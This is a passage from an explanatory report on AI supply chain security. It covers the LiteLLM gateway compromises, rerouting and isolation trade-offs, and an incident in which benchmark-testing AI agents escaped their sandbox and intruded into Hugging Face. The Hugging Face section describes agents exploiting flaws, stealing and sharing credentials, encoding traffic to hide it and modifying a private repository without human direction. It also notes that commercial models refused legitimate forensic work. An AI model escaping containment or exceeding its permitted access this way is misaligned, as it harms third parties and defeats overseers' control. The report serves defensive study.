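|---|---|---|
| Way in | A malicious scanner stole a publishing token | An unrevoked key led to three GitHub tokens |
| Method of publishing | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | About 103 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Clean | Malicious for up to two and a half hours |

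The March compromise did not affect the official Docker images because their build used fixed versions of its dependencies, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Afterwards, LiteLLM put testing and release in separate repositories, stopped using long-lived publishing tokens, made Docker release tags unchangeable and began signing its images.

These were sensible defences against a repeat of March, when the attackers bypassed the pipeline. In October the attacker controlled the pipeline, so a customer who checked for LiteLLM's signature would have accepted the malicious image. The TanStack packages had the same weakness. Since November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, which prevents theft of the signing key but wouldn't by itself have stopped the October release.

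A one-day waiting period would have worked both times, because PyPI offered each malicious version for less than two hours.

The damage from the March attack is uncertain. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack exposed about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that CloudSEK reconstructed these figures and said they need independent verification, so they aren't a count of confirmed victims.

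### Why a gateway is harder to isolate than a model

If the hospital isolates a bad model, it loses one source of answers. A gateway is harder to deal with because it stores the keys to every supplier. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, calls these the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems. Even after the hospital isolates the gateway, a thief can use stolen keys from any computer until they are revoked.

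The gateway often also does the rerouting, sending requests to supplier B if supplier A fails. This doesn't help when the gateway itself is malicious, because requests still pass through the attacker's program on their way to B. Something outside the gateway has to redirect the traffic instead, such as the application or a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers.

A second gateway helps only if it differs from the first. Two gateways that both loaded the "latest" image would probably have picked up the same malware on 21 October. A standby should therefore run an older, reviewed version and store its keys where the main gateway can't read them.

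Setting up a replacement in a hurry has its own risks. For *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. If a company replaced a compromised gateway with one configured this way, the next attacker would not need malware to get in.

### How rerouting works

Consider an invented online shop with a support assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up orders and issues small refunds. The assistant sends its requests through a LiteLLM gateway to supplier A. Several mechanisms decide what happens when something fails:

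- **Health checks.** The gateway sends A a small test request every 30 seconds, or counts errors in real requests. After several failures it marks A as unhealthy.
- **Fallback order.** A written list gives the next choices: supplier B, then a small model on the shop's own servers, then a message that offers a human agent.
- **Circuit breaker.** After five failures in a row, the gateway stops trying A for a minute, so customers don't each have to wait for a timeout. It then sends one trial request. If that succeeds, traffic returns to A.
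- **Version rollback.** The shop replaces the gateway's software with an earlier version and leaves the suppliers unchanged.

Engineers designed the first three for outages, but a compromised component may not cause one. A gateway that copies keys in the background can still answer promptly and correctly, so it passes its health checks. The signal to switch has to come from something other than those checks, such as a hash that matches one in a published warning or an unexpected connection to litellm.dev.

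A circuit breaker that opens for security reasons should stay open until the shop has evidence that the replacement gateway is clean. If the shop's load balancer cut off the malicious gateway with an ordinary breaker, the breaker would send a trial request after a minute, get a successful response and return all the traffic.

Rerouting can also go wrong without any attacker, as incident reports from LiteLLM show.

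| Month in 2026 | Failure | Consequence for a security response |
|---|---|---|
| February | Follow-up requests failed when the gateway sent them under another organisation's key | New keys can break conversations that have already started |
| February | An access rule for all of a supplier's models rejected a newly added one | The shop's own rules can block the backup |
| April | An unreachable database froze gateways, and Kubernetes killed them | Isolation can destroy evidence in memory |
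| July | Teams' daily spending doubled or tripled while answers stayed correct | A successful reply doesn't show what it cost |
| September | Records of failed attempts filled the memory of gateways | Isolation can overload the gateway |

The September failure occurred only when a supplier kept failing while Redis, a separate store for temporary data, was unreachable. The record of each failed attempt roughly doubled in size with every retry, and one process reached 61 GB of memory. LiteLLM has fixed this bug, but cutting a gateway off from the network produces both conditions, so similar bugs could surface during isolation. It is better to stop new requests from reaching the gateway before cutting its connections.

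Rollback is less simple than it looks, because a version without the malware can still have other flaws. In March, LiteLLM told users to pin their installations to version 1.82.6 or earlier. It later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks API keys. Users who had followed the advice by installing 1.82.6 therefore had to change versions again to remove that flaw.

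In October, LiteLLM similarly recommended version 1.106.2 while it was already giving enterprise customers a fix for another vulnerability, which it planned to disclose on the 27th. A rollback therefore needs an end date.

Running old releases for too long is also risky. FutureSearch, whose engineer first flagged the March malware, got into the habit of running a release or two behind. It later deployed an old version with a billing problem that LiteLLM had fixed three weeks earlier.

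### What changes when another model answers

Suppose the shop's traffic moves to supplier B. The prompts were written and tested with A's model, so B's answers may be worse even if B's model is generally as good. B may also format its tool calls differently, which can make an order lookup fail. That failure is easy to notice, but if B's model misreads the returns policy, it produces a fluent wrong answer that is harder to catch.

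Safety behaviour changes as well. B's model might refuse harmless questions about batteries or knives. More seriously, a customer could send a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and B's model might follow it where A's would have ignored it. The shop can limit the damage by switching off the refund tool during the reroute, so that the assistant still answers questions but staff issue the refunds.

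B may also process messages in another country, keep them for longer or use subcontractors that the shop's contracts don't allow. Nobody can resolve these issues in the ten minutes after an alert, so the fallback list should include only suppliers that the shop has already approved for this kind of data. If none qualifies, the shop should display an "assistant unavailable" message rather than transfer the data unlawfully.

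Finally, the backup may cost more. If A charges $0.004 per answer and B charges $0.012 (invented prices), 50,000 answers a day cost $600 instead of $200. Lost caching can add to this, because suppliers charge less for text they have recently processed, such as the long instructions at the start of every request, and a new supplier starts with nothing in its cache. In LiteLLM's July incident, the share of text served from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, which is why spending rose so much. A spending limit set for A could therefore shut down the backup the first time traffic is heavy.

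### A worked response for the support assistant

The shop's gateway runs in four containers, which restart at 12:05 UTC on 21 October and load the malicious "main-stable" image. The shop gets a warning at 13:30. The shop and the times below are invented, but the malware and the warning match the October attack.

| Time | Step | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 13:30 | Find affected workloads | A trusted warning names the version and image hash |
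| 13:32 | Refuse new starts | The same warning |
| 13:35 | Cut outbound traffic | The inventory shows a running copy |
| 13:36 | Preserve evidence | The cut is in place |
| 13:37 | Revoke keys | The malicious copy could have read them |
| 13:45 | Switch to a clean gateway | The standby passes a short test |
| 14:00 | Test more fully | The standby is answering a small share of customers |
| Days later | Restore normal service | A reviewed release is available and the old keys no longer work |

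To find affected workloads, the shop searches its inventory for LiteLLM 1.107.0 and for the image's hash. A record that lists only the tag "main-stable" isn't enough, because that tag pointed to a clean image in the morning and a malicious one at noon. The search finds the four containers and a nightly test job that installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. If that job finished at 12:40, it wouldn't appear in a later list of running programs, even though it could already have leaked its keys.

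The shop should also search a longer period than the reported exposure. In March the packages were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM asked anyone who had installed it during a window of more than five hours to check. The shop shouldn't wait for a formal vulnerability record either. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the machine-readable record of the March attack, is timestamped 16:15 UTC, more than five hours after the first malicious upload. A scanner that relied on it would have found the packages only after PyPI had removed them.

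To block new starts, the shop sets its admission control to reject the image by its hash, along with any container that includes LiteLLM 1.107.0. A rule that rejected everything called LiteLLM would also block the clean standby. Admission control doesn't stop the four containers already running. If one crashes, Kubernetes can restart it without another admission check, because it has already approved the workload.

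The shop blocks all outbound connections from the four containers except one to its evidence store. The assistant now shows a message offering a human agent. Some network controls leave existing connections open, so the shop has to confirm in its logs that traffic has stopped. If the gateway had been allowed to contact only approved suppliers from the start, the theft through litellm.dev would probably have failed.

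To preserve evidence, the shop copies the containers' memory, disks and logs before anyone deletes them. It should pause automatic restarts first. Once the gateway loses its database, Kubernetes may treat the gateway as crashed and replace it, as in LiteLLM's April incident, and the contents of its memory are lost. The shop should also keep logs outside the affected system, since Markovic reports that LiteLLM's attacker deleted records of the malicious jobs.

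**Revoking keys** should start while the copying is still under way, because the thief can use the keys until they are revoked. They include the suppliers' keys, the database password, the cloud credentials and the token for the order system. If the shop creates new keys and enters them in the old gateway, the malware can steal those too. Revoking a key may also break another service that shares it with the assistant.

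The worst error is to miss a key, which made the October attack on LiteLLM possible. Afterwards, the shop should try each old key to confirm that the supplier rejects it. It should also check the suppliers' usage records for any requests since 12:05 that it didn't make.

**Switch.** The load balancer sends requests to the standby gateway, which runs version 1.106.2 with its own keys. If the standby fails its test, the application can connect directly to supplier B. A direct connection needs less software, but it bypasses the gateway's spending limits, filters and logs, and requires the application to hold supplier B's key.

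**Test.** The shop sends 100 saved customer questions to the standby and compares the answers with approved ones. The set should include order lookups, hidden instructions and conversations already in progress. LiteLLM's February failure affected only follow-up requests, so a test using only new conversations would have missed it. The shop needs to set the pass mark in advance, when nobody is under pressure to get the assistant back.

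To restore the service, the shop builds new containers from a reviewed image and discards the old ones. Repairing a machine in place is riskier. Park explains that the installer, pip, is itself a Python program, so using it to install a clean version would restart the malware unless someone had deleted the malicious files first.

Traffic can then return in stages, and the refund tool comes back last. The shop may have to run on the standby for some time. In March, nearly a week passed between the attack and LiteLLM's next clean version.

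### When automatic isolation is worth its cost

The shop could let software take some of these steps without waiting for a person. The decision to allow this depends on the probability *p* that the gateway is compromised, the loss *L* that could still be avoided, the share *e* of that loss that isolation would prevent, and the cost *C* of interrupting the service.

If the shop does nothing, its expected loss is *p × L*. If it isolates the gateway, it pays *C* whether or not the alarm is right, and its expected loss is *p × (1 − e) × L + C*. Isolation is cheaper when:

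*p × e × L > C*, or equivalently *p > C / (e × L)*

Suppose *L* is $1 million and isolation prevents all of it, so *e* is 1. If an interruption costs $20,000, the shop should isolate the gateway when the probability is above 2%. If a working standby reduces that cost to $2,000, the threshold drops to 0.2%. These amounts are invented. The table also shows the thresholds when isolation prevents less of the loss.

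| Share of loss prevented (*e*) | Threshold without rerouting (*C* = $20,000) | Threshold with rerouting (*C* = $2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 1% |

The low values of *e* are realistic for a gateway. If the keys were exfiltrated at 12:05 and the shop isolates the gateway at 13:35, much of the remaining loss will come from other people using those keys. Combining isolation with fast revocation would give a much higher *e*, but revocation adds to *C*.

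Rerouting makes weak alerts more useful because it lowers the cost of acting on them. In the illustrative Hugging Face calculation, about 5 of 231 alerts were correct, or 2.2%. If *e* is 1, isolating a service after an alert of that quality would prevent an expected loss of about $21,600. That is slightly more than the $20,000 cost of an interruption without a standby, and more than ten times the $2,000 cost with one.

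The $2,000 figure assumes that the reroute works. If it fails one time in ten and the shop then suffers the full interruption, the expected cost is 0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $20,000 = $3,800, and the threshold rises to 0.38%. A standby that nobody has tried for a year might fail much more often.

Each action also needs its own threshold. Refusing new starts might cost $50 and prevent a tenth of the loss, so it would be worth doing at a probability as low as 0.05%. The shop could let software refuse new starts on almost any credible warning, but require better evidence before cutting off a working gateway.

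*p* is the hardest number to obtain, because the risk scores that existing frameworks produce aren't probabilities. An exact match with the hash in LiteLLM's warning puts *p* close to 1, so the shop wouldn't need the formula. The formula matters most for ambiguous signs, such as a gateway contacting an unfamiliar address, where the shop would have to estimate *p* from how often similar alerts turned out to be right.

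An attacker who learned which alerts trigger a reroute could also exploit a low threshold, setting off an alert to push customers onto a weaker model or run up the shop's bill. A limit on how often software may switch would contain this, as long as a confirmed hash match can override the limit.

There appears to be no published test of automatic rerouting after a supply chain compromise. The trials of AttestChain and the 2025 agentic framework did not go beyond the build pipeline. LiteLLM's incident reports describe real failures, but these were caused by software faults and ordinary outages.

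A basic test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could put a harmless program into a copy of a gateway, have it send out decoy keys, and then trigger the response. They could measure how long requests kept passing through the compromised gateway, how many decoy keys still worked an hour later, how many conversations broke, and how much worse the backup's answers were. The first two results would help estimate *e*, and the other two *C*.

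## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. They apparently did not change the public models, but it took more than two days to shut them out. An intruder inside Hugging Face might be able to change a model that thousands of organisations already trust, under its real publisher's name, whereas the publishers of November's malicious models controlled only their own accounts.

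The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks AI agents to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the benchmark. They uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose confidential files while processing it. They then used other flaws and stolen credentials to get deeper into the company's systems. According to the website breached.company, about 700 agents took part in the attack, with no person directing them.

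### From entry to recovery

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the company's technical timeline, published on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents worked from other organisations' systems for the first two days, so the table starts with the first confirmed disclosure from a Hugging Face server, on a Saturday. The times in the table come from both companies' reports, except for one from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

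| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A server discloses confidential files | |
| 11 July, 05:04 | The agents share stolen production credentials with each other | 26 minutes |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a server | 11 hours 29 minutes |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator access to several clusters (groups of machines run by Kubernetes) | 18 hours 5 minutes |
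| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team cuts network access | 57 hours 36 minutes |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has rebuilt the compromised machines | About 5 days |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | About 9 days |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't say when the first alert came or when somebody recognised the attack. The security training institute SANS, drawing on a debrief by Hugging Face, says that alerts arrived over the weekend with the wrong severity and that nobody on call received a page. If so, at least 14 hours passed between the first alert and the agents' last action, counting the weekend in UTC.

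The parts of a recovery also end at different times. By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the entry routes and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, but it had only begun a wider replacement of secrets and was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer data.

### Alerts that woke nobody

Hugging Face's monitoring of running programs and its SIEM both produced plenty of signals, and it used a language model to separate real threats from daily noise. Hugging Face says that correlating these signals revealed the compromise.

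Accounts of what went wrong differ. According to noze, the signals were never combined during the attack. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the software did combine them correctly but failed to rate the result as critical and page the on-call team. Hatagale's account fits the company's disclosure better. If it is right, the repair needed is a new rule for when to page people, rather than better analysis to connect the signals.

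Rating each event separately may have contributed. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, writes in a summary for SANS that the agents' early exploration appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. A security team could instead raise the rating when many weak signals come from the same server or account.

Paging a responder earlier could have kept the agents from getting administrator access. If their first command had triggered a page and a responder had cut network access within an hour, at 17:07 on Saturday, the agents would already have had credentials from that morning, but not the administrator access they gained at 22:43. Cutting network access at midnight would have been too late to prevent that, although 29% of the recorded actions came after midnight.

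People carried out the main response. They cut network access, revoked credentials and rebuilt machines, and the published accounts describe no automatic isolation. The automatic protection came from rules that engineers had written beforehand:

- A filter rejected an attempt to make a server fetch a forbidden internal address.
- Network rules blocked connections to the hub's main database.
- Cloud permissions refused changes that the agents tried to make.

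Other rules were missing, including one to make admission control reject containers with full access to the machine beneath them. The agents used such a container to take over a machine. They also benefited from a shared credential that somebody had mistakenly given administrator rights across several clusters. The lack of damage was partly luck. According to Hatagale, the agents issued their most destructive cloud commands in a test mode that changes nothing.

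The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) warns that basic security hygiene alone can't stop autonomous agents. noze puts more weight on ordinary mistakes, such as the shared credential. The evidence from July mostly supports noze, since the agents got furthest where ordinary restrictions were missing, although better permissions wouldn't have alerted anyone on Saturday night.

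OpenAI had also underestimated a warning. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, its monitoring flagged unusual scanning inside the test environment. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, six days after Hugging Face shut them out. Responders began stopping the evaluation 5 hours and 34 minutes later.

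### Reconstructing 17,000 events

After containment, the security team had to work out which credentials the agents had taken. It gave the log of more than 17,000 events to AI analysis agents, which did in hours what Hugging Face says would usually take days. The team first tried commercial models, but they refused much of the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company.

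The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a plain search of the logs found only about a quarter of the exposed secrets, according to noze. A team that revoked only those would have left the rest working. The LiteLLM attack in October began with a single key that nobody had revoked.

Some outside evidence suggests that replacing the credentials worked. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI's report confirms this for two credentials, too few to show that Hugging Face had found them all.

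The team also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. Lee explains that the agents had scattered benchmark code that responders couldn't distinguish from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding was safer than deciding which files were harmless.

### What the agents reached and whether they changed it

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents did | Known changes |
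|---|---|---|
| Servers that process datasets | Ran code on 41 of them | Yes, and the company rebuilt compromised machines |
| Customers' content | Accessed five datasets that appear to hold benchmark challenges and solutions | None reported |
| Dataset servers' internal database | Read it | None |
| Hub's main database | Tried to connect and failed | None |
| Private source code | Downloaded four repositories and modified one | Yes, but the change never reached production |
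| Published packages and container images | Gained write access to source code that could have affected them | None, according to hash checks |
| Public models | No reported tampering | None found |

Hugging Face has stronger evidence for its published packages and container images than for public models and datasets. It compared the packages and images with their expected hashes, and they matched. For the models and datasets, it says only that it found no evidence of tampering. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach calls such findings bounded because they depend on which records investigators reviewed. To verify every model the same way as the packages, the company would need a hash of each file, recorded before the attack and stored out of the agents' reach.

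In addition to its own logs, Hugging Face used records recovered from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, and matched their commands with activity on its systems. Network records also ruled out bulk copying from the dataset servers' database. OpenAI's separate investigation lists no change to an existing public model among the key events before and during the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also examines the incident from outside, but it covers the agents' conduct rather than the integrity of the hub's files.

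Accounts differ on whether the intruders changed any source code. According to noze's summary of the July timeline, a review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. In August, OpenAI reported that agents had modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal and triggered an automatic build job. The proposal was closed, and the branch disappeared without a merge or release. The accounts could both be right if the review covered only what remained in the repositories, but it would then have been narrower than its wording suggests.

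The agents also published malicious datasets on the hub and used public dataset repositories to pass commands and store stolen data. OpenAI says they "repurposed" one such repository but doesn't say who owned it. The statement that no public dataset was altered therefore seems reliable only for the datasets that customers use.

Leaked user credentials offered another way to alter public files. On 10 July, before entering Hugging Face's own systems, an agent found that a public dataset contained 14 valid credentials with write access. Anyone holding one could have changed that user's models, and the change would have looked like a normal update. No report says the agents did this to an existing model. But doing so wouldn't have required breaking into Hugging Face, so a clean check of the company's internal systems can't rule it out for every account.

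### What customers could do

A hospital would first need to find every system that downloads from the hub, including libraries that fetch a model when a program first runs. It should also list applications hosted on the hub and access tokens stored in build pipelines. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their tokens and review recent account activity.

How much an intrusion could affect the hospital depends on how each service gets its files.

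| How the service uses the hub | If the hub goes offline | If someone alters a file there |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the latest model at startup | It can't restart | It loads the altered file |
| Uses a mirror that copies updates automatically | It keeps running | The mirror may pass on the altered file |
| Uses a stored copy and checks its hash | It keeps running | It keeps using the original |
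| Runs on Hugging Face's machines | It stops | The hospital may have no file to check |

Hugging Face apologised for any disruption but reported no outage of public downloads, so the intrusion didn't show whether stored copies would have kept customers running through one. A hospital with stored copies could still have refused new downloads, without interrupting its chatbot, during the eleven days between the first announcement and the detailed account of which customer content the agents had accessed.

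The models a hospital needs take up little space, since twenty files of 4.5 GB each total 90 GB. A customer can protect its current services by storing copies, but it can't easily replace the hub as a source of new models and fixes. Many other customers would be looking for a substitute at the same time.

The hospital can start by checking when it downloaded each file. A copy from before 9 July predates all recorded activity in the July campaign, although it could be malicious for other reasons. The hospital should check later copies against a hash it recorded earlier, a publisher's signature, or a hash the publisher supplies outside the hub. A matching hash from the hub itself would be weaker evidence.

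Mirrors can become another shared weakness. OpenAI used Artifactory, which stores packages and container images, so that its test machines wouldn't contact public sites directly. Beginning on 9 July, an agent exploited a flaw in Artifactory to place its own container image under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload downloaded it. A workload that required the original image's hash would have rejected the substitute.

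### What Hugging Face changed and what vendors claim

Hugging Face closed the code-execution paths and introduced stricter admission control. It also changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked all workloads in the cluster from reaching the cloud service that had given the agents machine credentials. These changes address the known route and the missed alert, but in its announcement Hugging Face did not report any test of how quickly the new process contains an attack.

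The defenders told SANS that they should have had decoys, such as fake credentials that no legitimate program would use. Agents that try everything they find are likely to trigger them, and an alert from a decoy is easier to trust than one about an unusual login. The defenders also acknowledged that they hadn't yet checked their emergency analysis model for hidden behaviour. Other organisations could approve and test such a model before an incident.

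Security companies have used the attack to promote their products. Elastic says its existing rules watch for this kind of behaviour, and it maps each stage of the intrusion to a rule. The map shows that relevant rules exist, but not how highly the product would have ranked their alerts, which matters because Hugging Face already had alerts. Mitiga's *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* says the company modelled the attack against its own platform and scored itself on four points, so Mitiga both designed and judged the test. Mitiga's *Under 3 Minutes* describes rebuilding the product to bring the company's part of the response time below three minutes, a figure that excludes the customer's part.

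OpenAI also says, according to breached.company, that the software that now reads its deployed models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The software wasn't running on these evaluations, so OpenAI is also judging in hindsight.

Hatagale, whose company sells security testing, proposes a better comparison, in which researchers replay the recorded attack in an instrumented copy of the system and note which action first triggers an alert. They would also run legitimate dataset jobs to see whether the same rule fires on those. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* offers a visual replay of 17,613 actions, with sensitive details removed, which could help researchers design the test. According to the daily counts in noze, 4,914 of those actions came before 11 July. A product that first paged someone at action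 12,600 would have done so early on 12 July, after the agents had gained administrator access.

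## How these frameworks compare with existing security operations

During the July intrusion, Hugging Face had logs, correlation software and a language model to sort its alerts, but nobody on call received a page. Many organisations have similar tools. Their security operations centres (SOCs) already have inventories, scores and playbooks, and often more alerts than staff can read, so an AI supply chain framework has to add something to these.

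### From a log entry to a response

Suppose the gateway behind the hospital's chatbot contacts an unfamiliar address at two in the morning. The firewall logs the connection, and the cloud provider logs that someone used the gateway's credentials from a new location. The SIEM collects both entries, a correlation rule connects them, and the SOC gets one alert. Some SOCs also run extended detection and response (XDR) products, which store and analyse data from computers, networks, user accounts and cloud services in one place.

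An analyst then has to decide whether the alert matters. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three tiers of staff. The first sorts alerts, the second investigates incidents, and the third does forensics and looks for attacks that no tool has flagged. For the gateway, a first-tier analyst would check what the machine does, who owns it and whether anyone has reported the address. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described using language models for related tasks, such as interpreting logs from an unfamiliar device, writing reports and training new staff.

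If the attack looks real, the SOAR platform runs a playbook, which might open a ticket, copy the gateway's memory and block the address. Some platforms close an alert, pass it to a person or contain the threat automatically, depending on the confidence level the software assigns to its assessment. The hospital might let software block a single address at any hour but require a manager to approve taking the chatbot offline.

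*Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and CISA, says automated actions "do not replace human incident responders", as quoted in D3 Security's *CISA's New SOAR Guidance Shows Where Automation Must Go Next*. ContraForce's *How MSSPs Can Implement the New CISA Guidance for SIEM and SOAR* reports that the guidance also warns that a badly configured SOAR may mistake normal behaviour for an incident and isolate it.

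### Alert fatigue and automatic triage

Researchers found that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large SOC were linked to a true attack. The rarity of real attacks therefore limits SOC tools, as it does malware scanners on Hugging Face. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity or trusting a tool's rating, and attackers can hide among the alerts that analysts skip. According to *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), field studies consistently find that the main cost of a SOC is analysts' time, most of which goes on false positives.

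Machine learning can reduce this burden. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies. Some of the best evidence comes from the few that used real alerts or involved working analysts.

| Tool | Test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning filter (2021) | One organisation's SIEM alerts | Caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts, with 0.001% false positives | One organisation, private data |
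| Filter combined with SIEM and SOAR (2023) | Enterprise logs | 53% fewer false positives | No long-term follow-up |
| DeepCASE, which groups similar event sequences for analysts to label (2022) | Real and synthetic enterprise data | About 90% less work for analysts | An attacker could in theory inject misleading events |
| Microsoft's GPT-4 assistant (2023) | 149 novice analysts | 26% faster and 7% more accurate | Microsoft tested its own product, unblinded |

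Only nine of the 87 studies had field evidence of this kind. Four of those nine share authors with the survey, including the first two in the table. The other 78 used public benchmarks, simulations or limited data. Only one of the 87 showed that a method worked in more than one environment. This matters because a model can learn patterns that hold only where it was trained. For example, it may learn to ignore a machine that was always harmless in training because it was the company's own scanner.

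Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work. The case for autonomy in AI supply chain frameworks is even weaker because AttestChain's main test used simulated builds and AGIL has no prototype.

Classifying alerts accurately also doesn't guarantee sensible containment. *OpenSec* (2026) gives the example of a model that classifies 94% of alerts correctly but takes containment action on 97% of them, including those it should have ignored. In its simulated incidents, GPT-5.2 acted at the fourth step, before the attacker had moved to other machines, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the episode before acting. Both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. A SOC still has to measure how often a newer model contains something harmless, particularly because an attacker can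 plant text in a file to provoke that mistake.

### What the AI frameworks borrowed

Most parts of the AI frameworks have a direct ancestor in ordinary security.

| Existing practice | AI counterpart | What carries over | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM | AIBOM | Searching for a bad component and everything that contains it | A supplier can change a hosted model without anyone updating the list |
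| ATT&CK | ATLAS | Shared names for attack techniques, which help teams compare incidents and plan tests | Knowing a technique's name may not help when the attack is an ordinary sentence |
| Vulnerability score | System risk score | Ranking what to examine first | Nobody has checked the system scores against later incidents |
| Host isolation | Workload isolation | Cutting off networks and credentials | Stolen keys still work elsewhere, and bad answers may already be in patients' records |
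| Failover to a spare server | Model rerouting | Standbys, health checks and a staged return | The spare gives different answers, and a compromised service can pass its health checks |

Isolation is probably the practice that carries over best from existing security operations, because a container running a model can be isolated like any other container. System scores carry over least well, because nobody can test them as directly as they can test EPSS scores.

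ATLAS has drawn criticism from Cisco, which sells AI security products. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, propose a larger catalogue with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It also covers harmful content, which security catalogues usually leave out. A separate list for the supply chain has 22 types of threat:

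- seven in model files and their formats, such as code that runs on loading
- five that alter a model, such as poisoned training data or a malicious adapter
- five in packages and distribution, such as a compromised registry
- five that appear when the model runs, such as data theft

The list was specific enough to cover November's malicious GGUF files almost a year in advance, since it includes both template injection and hidden executables. A SOC could have used those entries to plan a test, but it would still have needed a scanner that checked the right place to detect the files.

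Chang and colleagues rate their framework "Yes" on all seven dimensions of a comparison table, and ATLAS "Yes" on one. They chose the dimensions, so the table mainly shows what Cisco set out to include. They reasonably criticize ATLAS for lagging behind new threats because it relies on documented attacks. Their objection that it doesn't prescribe controls seems too harsh, because ATLAS lists mitigations, and Huang and colleagues based their risk score on them. Cisco's mapping from attacks to controls was unfinished when the report came out.

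### Five practical differences

| | A SOC today | AI supply chain frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | Activity on machines, accounts and networks across the organisation | Components, their origins and sometimes their behaviour, often within one pipeline or service |
| What triggers action | Correlated events, or an analyst's judgement | A failed policy check, a high risk score or a published warning |
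| Speed | Seconds for a prepared step, but hours or days if nobody notices the alert | Milliseconds to minutes in most designs and tests |
| Cost of a false alarm | An analyst's time, or one machine or account out of use | A blocked release, or worse answers for everyone who uses the model |
| Who is accountable | Usually the SOC and the system's owner | Often unsettled between the SOC, the AI team, the application's owner and the supplier |

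The speeds in the table aren't directly comparable, because a framework's designers usually time only the software. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, defines a fuller measure, detection-to-containment latency. It runs from the start of an incident until somebody has confirmed that the danger is contained, the system has switched to a safe fallback or a person has taken control. *SoK* doesn't report measured times, so the minutes below for the hospital's gateway are invented.

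| Step | People approve isolation | Same, with instant isolation | Isolation approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Check that the alert is real | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Work out what it means | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reach the right person | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Get approval | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Isolate the gateway | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Confirm that it worked | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total minutes** | **72** | **67** | **37** |

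Deciding in advance saves 35 minutes here, compared with five for instant isolation. The hospital could get most of the benefit from a written rule and its existing SOAR platform. The rule has to be narrow, though, because it removes the human review that might have caught a mistake.

AI can also appear to speed up triage without saving any time overall. Ndichu and colleagues propose dividing the manual investigation time by the time with AI, including the minutes an analyst spends checking the result. If an investigation takes 20 minutes by hand, and the AI version takes one minute to run, 14 to check and five for the remaining work, the ratio is 1 and the tool has saved no time.

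### When the shutdown does the harm

Isolating a shop's support assistant costs money, but isolating software that helps run a power grid could cut off electricity, so a false alarm could cause the same harm as an attack. Thapa and colleagues note that operators of critical infrastructure run continuously, have few chances to test changes and tolerate few false alarms.

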